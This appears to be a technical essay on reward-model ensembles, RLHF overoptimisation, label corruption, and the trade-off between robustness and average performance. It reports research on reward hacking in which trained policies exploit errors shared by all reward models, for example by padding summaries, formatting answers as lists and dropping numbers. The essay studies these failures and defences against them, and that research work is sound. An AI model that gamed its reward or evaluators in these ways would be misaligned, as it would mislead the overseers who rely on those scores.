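Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. The main tests used an ensemble of five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons from 46,000 prompts. The five models differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so Coste and colleagues also ran every test with 25 per cent of the labels reversed.

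In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't end it without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and this lowered performance significantly. Four or five reward models worked better than three, with little difference between four and five.

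Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's β in the variance rule too, which gives λ = 50 when β = 0.01. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning. With five reward models and β = 0.01, the exact formula exceeds the lowest of their rewards by at most 0.02 points, so using the same β for both would in practice mean using the minimum. But Hahami and colleagues say that the settings can differ, and that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

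### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training, as in Coste and colleagues' work.

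The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining ranked different answers best out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the answers that the others ranked highest.

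Separate pretraining made the ensemble more effective. In best-of-n sampling on the summarisation task, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. Using the minimum score generally worked worse than the other rules, but it did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on this task.

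Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for tricks that the whole ensemble rewarded. They found several:

- A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

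If even the lowest of the models' scores is too high, no rule for combining the scores can remove the error. The models had all learned from the same comparisons, and they extrapolated in the same direction when the policy moved far from those comparisons.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this limit exact. Suppose each of J models has an error made up of a shared part c and its own independent part u. Then

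$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

With five models, if Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 4, the disagreement is 3.2 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.8. If Var(c) is 2 and Var(u) is 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4 and the variance of the mean's error is 2.1. The variance rule would deduct eight times as much in the first case, even though the mean is more accurate there.

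No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all the models share. If an answer's true quality were 2 points lower and every model's error 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality or a further assumption.

Shared errors also limit the value of adding models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how much the highest-scoring of K answers can be overrated. The bound grows as $\sqrt{\ln K}$, like the optimiser's curse. With a correlation of 0.5, five models lower the bound by 23 per cent compared with a single model, and an unlimited number would lower it by 29 per cent. Five independent models would lower it by 55 per cent.

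### The price of diversity

Pretraining each member separately takes the most compute of any way to diversify an ensemble, because pretraining accounts for most of the compute used to train a language model. Many developers instead share nearly all the weights between members. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys designs that need less compute, including several small output layers ("heads") on one network, small sets of added weights for each member, and dropout. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three heads achieved a gold reward similar to that of three full reward models, after one pass through the data instead of three.

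That result, like those of Coste and colleagues, came from a simulated gold model. Heads on one network all receive the same representation of an answer. If that representation leaves out whether a claim is true, none of the heads can penalise a false claim. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison suggests that sharing a network to save computing resources weakens the protection somewhat, although even their separately pretrained models learned from the same kind of web text and the same human comparisons.

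### Protecting the direction of each update

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one reward model. The training algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is called the answer's *advantage*. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a reward model error that reverses the sign can make a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

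The method asks how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign. The model's last layer computes the score as $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, where h is the network's internal description of the answer. For an answer with advantage A, the smallest change in w that can bring the advantage to zero has length

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average description. This is the same geometry as the worst-case shift for a linear classifier, with the adversary now moving the weights instead of the inputs. If the adversary may change w by a length of up to ε, the worst-case advantage is A multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ.

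Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, one at distance 2 from the group's average and the other at distance 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the ordinary answer's update is multiplied by 0.6 and the unusual answer's by −1, so training makes the unusual answer less likely. Ono and colleagues choose ε to reverse the updates for a fixed share of the answers in each batch. That share was 40 per cent in one set of tests, which makes the method much more aggressive than ignoring doubtful answers.

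They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with human reference answers that each policy won, according to a separate judge model:

| Training | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Instructions: Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
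| Ordinary | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance rule | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Sign protection | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Sign protection helped most with the smallest model and added no time per step. But on summaries with Qwen 1.5B it did slightly worse than ordinary training, while another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, reached 78.3 per cent.

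The ensemble did worse than Coste and colleagues' findings would suggest. With Pythia 1B, it ended below its starting point. Its three reward models were each smaller than the single one used in the other runs, to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't help with Pythia 1B. Several of the ensemble's figures come from single runs, so the exact gaps between methods are uncertain. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the judge's verdicts, which a developer without access to the true reward can't do.

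The method still needed a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without sign protection. The method also accounts only for errors in the last layer's weights, so, like an ensemble of heads, it misses errors in earlier layers. However, when Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, answers with a large Δ usually kept their sign, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

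### When somebody corrupts the labels

The comparisons can also contain errors. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an adversary who sees people's labels and may reverse up to C of them over K runs. The system compares each run with one fixed reference run, learns a reward from the labels, and tries to maximise the CVaR of its return.

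A false label does most damage when it concerns a kind of run that the system has rarely compared, because no other labels contradict it. The algorithm therefore reduces the weight of such comparisons, and it fixes each weight before the label arrives. The total CVaR lost over K runs, relative to the best policy, is then at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

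up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features in the reward and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the ordinary cost of learning by about 3 and the cost of corruption by 10. False labels about the worst runs gain influence by up to 1/α, the same factor by which CVaR raises the weight of those runs. In this bound, a risk-sensitive objective makes the system more vulnerable to corrupted feedback.

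In a small artificial problem with α = 0.2, 6,000 runs and 20 reversed labels, the algorithm's total loss was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that made the same allowance for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally lost between 5,367 and 5,505. A version that made no allowance for corruption sometimes lost less, but with 80 reversed labels its stated range for the reward never contained the true reward throughout a trial. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on the number of reversed labels in advance.

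Ni and Lai plan optimistically, choosing the policy whose CVaR could be highest given the labels so far. This makes sense in their setting because each run brings a new label, so trying an overrated policy soon produces evidence that it is worse than estimated. When a language model is trained against a fixed reward model, no new labels arrive to correct overestimates.

### Calibration where the policy ends up

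As with MOPO, deducting uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the model is badly wrong, and *RewardUQ* tests a version of this requirement. Each reward model outputs a range for every score, which implies a range for the probability that people prefer one answer to another. If the lower ends of these ranges average 60 per cent over a group of comparisons, but people preferred the first answer only 50 per cent of the time, the calibration error for that group is 10 points. Very wide ranges would always pass this test, so *RewardUQ* also scores how often a model is both confident and right. The size of the reward model and the network its training started from mattered most, and most earlier work would probably have done better starting from networks already tuned for reward modelling.

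Such tests use a fixed set of comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that accuracy on this set does not guarantee accuracy on the optimised policy's answers. Ono and colleagues found that under ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50 per cent, no better than guessing, as the KL divergence grew. With sign protection, it stayed around 60 per cent.

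Disagreement between the reward models increases with this drift. When Coste and colleagues trained against the mean reward of five models with clean labels, the variance between the models almost tripled. But a rise in average variance doesn't show that the variance is highest where the errors are worst. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also agreed on wrong scores for lists and overlong summaries.

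Training a policy conservatively on fixed data may not protect it from reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training can make the hacking worse once the policy starts to learn from its own answers, if the hacking comes from answers unlike the training data.

A developer can check calibration directly by collecting new judgements on the trained policy's answers and comparing the errors with the stated uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking with a judge trained on the reward models' preference data than with one that was not trained on them, presumably because the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors. A judge with independent errors can instead overstate the reward models' errors, since Afrin and Shihab prove that its noise looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They propose using two judges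 that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model. If the judges' errors are independent, comparing the ensemble's apparent errors under one judge with those under the other cancels the judges' noise and leaves the errors that the reward models share.

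## What conservatism costs in average performance

A developer can check a reward model against independent judges to learn roughly how large its errors are, but the check doesn't show how much performance to give up for protection against them. The *cost* of conservatism is the performance a cautious choice loses when the nominal model is right. Its *benefit* is the loss the choice avoids when the model is wrong.

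Plan A returns 10 points with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 7, and plan B always returns 6. Choosing plan B costs 1 point per evening if the model is right. If the true chance of failure is 30 per cent, plan A's mean falls to 1 and choosing plan B saves 5 points. Let q be the probability that the true rate is 30 rather than 10 per cent. Choosing plan B then changes the expected return by

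$$5q-(1-q)=6q-1,$$

which is positive if q is above 1/6. In general, caution pays on average if the probability of the error is higher than the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit.

In several experiments, conservatism reduced average performance modestly. Training on the worst tenth of runs lowered the hopper's mean return by 5 per cent, and the cautious vehicle's successful runs in the grid world had a 4 per cent higher cost. A KL penalty lowered a small language model's score by 8 points when a program checked the answers, but it prevented a larger model from collapsing when the reward came from a fallible judge.

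### The price of a modest budget

The loss of nominal performance caused by protection is usually called the price of robustness, after the title of a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Their method protects against up to Γ of the uncertain numbers in a problem taking their worst values. In one of their examples, a planner chooses which of 200 items to load, and each may weigh up to 10 per cent more or less than expected. With Γ at about 37, the value of the load falls by 1.5 per cent, from 5,592 to 5,506, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.6 per cent. Full protection lowers the value by 5.5 per cent.

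A simpler case shows why a small budget can give so much protection. Suppose the cleaning robot has 1,000 minutes for jobs that take 10 minutes on average, but each job may take up to 2 minutes more or less. The nominal plan has 100 jobs. Only 83 fit if the adversary can delay every job, but 96 fit if it can delay only 20, because 96 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 1,000. If each job is instead equally likely to be 2 minutes early or 2 minutes late, the plan with 100 jobs overruns 46 per cent of the time. The plan with 96 jobs overruns less than 2 per cent of the time, because early and late jobs mostly cancel out.

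The loss in average performance is small only when errors in different jobs tend to cancel, and Bertsimas and Sim likewise assume independent errors in their probability bound. If a new floor polish adds 2 minutes to every job, the plan with 96 jobs runs 152 minutes over. Protecting against an error that affects every job means scheduling 17 fewer jobs, rather than 4 fewer.

### The whole trade-off curve

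A designer who solves the problem for many budgets can plot nominal performance against worst-case performance. No policy on this curve can be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The curve is often flat near the nominal end, because many plans are almost as good as the best one under the nominal model and some of them are much less fragile.

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the entire curve for problems in which only the rewards are uncertain. For a policy with nominal performance P and worst-case performance R, they maximise

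$$\lambda P+(1-\lambda)R$$

for every λ between 0 and 1. Their algorithm starts at one end of the curve, finds the value of λ at which a different policy becomes better, moves to that policy and repeats. The designer can then look at the finished curve before choosing a point on it.

In one example, the operator of a machine that wears out decides at each stage whether to replace it at a known cost or keep running it at a cost that becomes more uncertain with wear. Moving from the least cautious policy to the most cautious one raises the cost under the nominal model by 1.97, from 16.79 to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, from 29.28 to 25.68. If these were the only two possibilities, the most cautious policy would have the lower average cost only if the worst case had a probability above 35 per cent.

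Xu and Mannor also simulated the policies with running costs drawn evenly from their possible ranges, so that the nominal costs were right on average. The policies based on nominal costs did well on average, and the cautious ones did better only on measures that penalised unusually high costs.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the curve much harder to compute, because the best action may depend on how the system reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the system can take a certain 5 points or an option that returns 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. Two routes lead to this choice. The first leads there under both models, so with equal weights the uncertain option is worth 6 and is better. The second leads there only in the worst case, where the certain 5 points are better than 4. A policy that considers only the current state can't make both choices,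 and a policy that remembers every route quickly becomes too large to compute.

Robust planning can also improve a performance guarantee. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian (2014) studied planners that save computation by treating groups of states as one. Planning robustly within each group reduced the bound on lost performance by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. The gain in actual performance may be much smaller than the improvement in the bound.

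### Would correct beliefs make caution unnecessary?

If λ is the probability that the nominal model is right, and the worst case is the only alternative, Xu and Mannor's weighted sum is an expected return. This suggests a serious objection to conservatism. A system with correct beliefs about its own errors could average over them and choose the plan with the highest expected return. At q = 1/10, plan A has a mean of 6.4 and the system chooses it. At q = 1/3, plan A's mean is 5 and the system chooses plan B. The system already chooses the cautious plan exactly when that plan has the higher mean, so adding a budget for an adversary can only lower its average return. A designer who insists on plan B at q = 1/10 loses an average of 0.4 points per evening.

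The objection also implies that designers who think a broken vase is worse than its score of −20 should change the score. The optimiser's curse does not affect a system with correct beliefs, because its estimates are already shrunk by the right amount.

One reply is that no system has such beliefs. Dietterich argues that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. This is true, but it doesn't justify caution by itself. A designer who wants a high average return and chooses plan B is in effect betting that q is above 1/6, even without naming a probability. Thinking this way is practical because the designer only has to judge whether q is above or below 1/6.

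A system also learns to estimate its own errors from limited data, so those estimates are partly wrong too. A planner that compares thousands of plans will tend to choose ones whose risks it underestimates. Singh, for example, found that the ensemble for the ANYmal robot greatly underestimated its own errors. If a system puts q at 5 per cent when 20 per cent would be right, it values plan A at 6.7 points and chooses it, but plan A is worth 5.8 and plan B is better.

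Defenders of the objection can answer that the system should correct q for its overconfidence. If someone has measured the overconfidence, this correction has much the same effect as caution. Otherwise, the system would need beliefs about the errors in its beliefs, with even less data to support them. The second reply is therefore convincing for most present systems, but it justifies only enough caution to offset the likely overconfidence.

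A system's beliefs may also leave out the error that matters. If none of its models includes stairs, the risk of falling down them affects neither the expected return it calculates nor a risk measure such as CVaR, so such omissions don't support the use of risk-sensitive objectives. They are a better reason to stay close to a policy with a long safe record, because that record reflects hazards that nobody thought to model.

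### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

The most thorough dispute over how much robustness lowers average performance concerns image classifiers. A barely visible change to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial training* defends against this by searching for the worst small change to each training image and training the network on the changed image. The limit on the size of the change applies to each image separately.

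*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95 per cent of the time. It also has many weak features, each of which is random noise with its mean shifted slightly from zero towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and noise of standard deviation 1, a shift of 0.03 is enough for their average to give the right label more than 99 per cent of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the means of all the weak features to the wrong side of zero while hardly affecting the strong one.

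The strong feature is misleading in 5 per cent of examples, so a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a misleading case from the other class, so the classifier gets it wrong at least four fifths of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that its accuracy under attack is at most 19 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

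Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (2019) that some features of real images predict the label well, but small changes to the image can reverse them. Adversarial training makes a network stop using these features. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on handwritten digits when training data were scarce, as other kinds of regularisation do, but lowered it when the network had more data.

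Nakkiran proposed an opposing view, that robustness and accuracy conflict because the classifiers are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support this view with a theorem about classifiers whose boundary between two classes can take any shape. Suppose the adversary can move each input by a distance ε. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the most robust classifier's boundary is at most a constant times ε away from it. If the accurate boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Under their assumptions, both labels are almost equally likely close to the accurate boundary, so a small shift in the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly.

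The theorem doesn't contradict the example with weak features, because ε counts as small only relative to the distance between the classes, and there a shift of 0.06 in every weak feature covers the gap between the two class averages. The guarantee for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, ε = 0.1 and a mid-range value for the constant in the exponent, this means about 10²⁰ examples, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of features.

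Linear classifiers face a trade-off between robustness and average performance. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier work has characterised this trade-off precisely and proved limits on what any algorithm can achieve. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) show that ordinary and adversarial training of a linear model generally converge to different classifiers, whatever the constant step size. They also show that adversarial training can be much slower. For any number of training steps, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps.

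*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones to measure the loss in average performance. The table shows average accuracies in per cent. The last column includes only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary network with the same architecture.

| Images and permitted change | Normal images | Under attack | Gap to the ordinary network, in points |
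|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), each pixel value by 3% of its range | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whole image by a length of 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each pixel value by 3% | 66.6 | 32.1 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), each pixel value by 1.6% | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

The ordinary accuracies come from published figures, so differences in training methods also affect the gaps. All the robust networks date from 2024 or earlier. Additional unlabelled images can improve the trade-off, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), which suggests that part of the gap comes from limited data. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable, but designers who used these networks did lose accuracy.

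Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on normal images depends on how often somebody attacks the classifier. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust network in the first row of the table is 7.9 points less accurate on normal images and 53.4 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore has higher average accuracy if more than about one image in eight is attacked. Few photo albums are attacked that often, but a filter for forbidden images might be.

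### Choosing a budget without knowing the truth

For errors that come from limited data, a designer can base the budget on a *confidence set*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose the robot follows plan A for n evenings and breaks the vase on a tenth of them. An approximate upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is

$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{n}}.$$

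After 100 evenings this limit is 14.9 per cent, above the 13.3 per cent at which the two plans tie, so a designer who plans for the limit chooses plan B. After about 220 evenings the limit falls below 13.3 per cent, and the designer switches to plan A. After 1,000 evenings it is 11.6 per cent.

A designer can use several confidence levels at once. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use nested sets, each with its own level. Suppose the designer is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 12 per cent and certain that it is at most 20 per cent. In the worst case that fits both statements, the average rate is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 20 = 12.8 per cent, and plan A is the better choice, with a mean of 6.16. Planning for 20 per cent alone would favour plan B. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) develops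 a related approach, which judges a policy by the performance it reaches with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, when the parameters are uncertain.

Confidence sets shrink as data accumulate, even if the model leaves out something important. A designer who suspects such an omission can set a minimum budget that doesn't shrink, and test it in held-out environments. With records from four buildings, for example, the designer can train on two with several budgets, pick the budget that works best in the third, and measure its performance in the fourth. The fourth building is needed because the chosen budget may have done best in the third partly by luck. This method covers the kinds of change that occur between the available buildings, but four buildings give little information about rare changes.

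With early stopping, the designer can choose the stopping point by measuring true performance at intervals during training and keeping the version with the best result. For a language model, this means asking people to compare its answers with those of an earlier version. Each measurement needs enough comparisons to show a decline. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points would be hard to see. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about 1.6 points.

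### Experience that a cautious system never gets

A system that avoids an action never collects the evidence that could show the action is safe. Suppose the true failure rate of plan A is only 5 per cent, which gives it a mean of 8.5, and that the robot has tried it on 20 evenings. Even if the vase survived every time, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent. A robot that plans for this limit therefore chooses plan B whatever happened on those evenings. Plan B never takes the robot past the vase, so the limit doesn't change, and the robot loses 2.5 points on average every evening from then on.

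A robot that uses the observed failure rate can get stuck too, but only if it breaks the vase at least three times in the 20 evenings, which has a probability of about 8 per cent. Penalties that fade with experience don't solve the problem by themselves, because they fade only for actions that the system keeps trying.

Deliberate trials can be worthwhile when mistakes are tolerable. Trying plan A for another 50 evenings loses 250 points on average if the true failure rate is 30 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent and the trial leads the robot to switch, it recovers the same amount after 100 evenings at 2.5 points each, and it has already gained 125 during the trial. When a mistake would be too harmful, the designer can sometimes gather the evidence another way, for instance by testing with a plastic vase.

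### When the cautious default does harm

A cautious system also needs a fallback, and these calculations assume that the fallback's results are known. The example assumes that Plan B always returns 6, but real fallbacks carry risks. If a robot stays on its dock, it leaves a spill on the floor, and somebody may slip. A self-driving car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a motorway. Dietterich notes that autonomous cars could greatly reduce the number of deaths from human error, so keeping them off the road until they are almost perfect would also result in deaths.

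Even a harmless fallback can lower average performance if the system uses it too often. Dietterich's group trained a detector on the letters A and B and tested whether it could recognise other letters as unfamiliar. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. Suppose a system with these error rates handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It refers about 95 unfamiliar cases and 4,950 familiar ones to a person, so 98 per cent of its referrals are false alarms. The people checking referrals may well stop looking carefully. Newer detectors may do better than this simple one, which was tested on a small problem, but any detector that has to catch nearly everything unfamiliar will reject some familiar cases.

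A designer should therefore estimate the fallback's losses in the same way as the bolder plan's. If plan B had a 10 per cent chance of a 20-point loss that the model left out, its mean would be 4 points, worse than plan A's even at a failure rate of 19 per cent.

### When averages matter and when tails do

Averages are the better guide when a system makes many small decisions, no single loss is serious, and its owner can correct a policy that turns out badly. Suppose the robot follows plan A for 1,000 evenings and the model is right. Its total return has a mean of 7,000 points and a standard deviation of about 285, compared with a certain 6,000 under plan B. Plan A has only about a one in 3,000 chance of ending up behind, so choosing plan B to avoid bad luck would give up about 1,000 points on average for almost no protection.

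An error in the estimated failure rate doesn't average out in this way. If the actual rate is 30 per cent, plan A earns about 1,000 points over the same period, 5,000 fewer than plan B. But a designer who checks the records will notice the error long before the thousandth evening and can switch plans. Dietterich lists personal assistants, advertising and recommendations among the uses where people can easily manage such errors.

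The tail of the distribution matters more when a loss can't be undone, such as extinction, or when it reduces what the system can do later. A similar problem arises when an investor stakes everything they own in every round. If each round adds 50 per cent or takes away 40 per cent with equal probability, average wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, but an investor with equally many good and bad rounds loses about 5 per cent per round. A few extremely lucky investors account for the growth in the average.

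Rare, severe outcomes also matter when many decisions fail together. Dietterich lists surgery, power grids, automated trading and autonomous weapons as high-stakes uses, and warns that one flaw repeated across a force of robots could be devastating. If a thousand robots in a thousand buildings run the same policy, their ordinary accidents average out within an evening, but a software update that makes them all misjudge wet floors can break a thousand vases before anyone checks the records.
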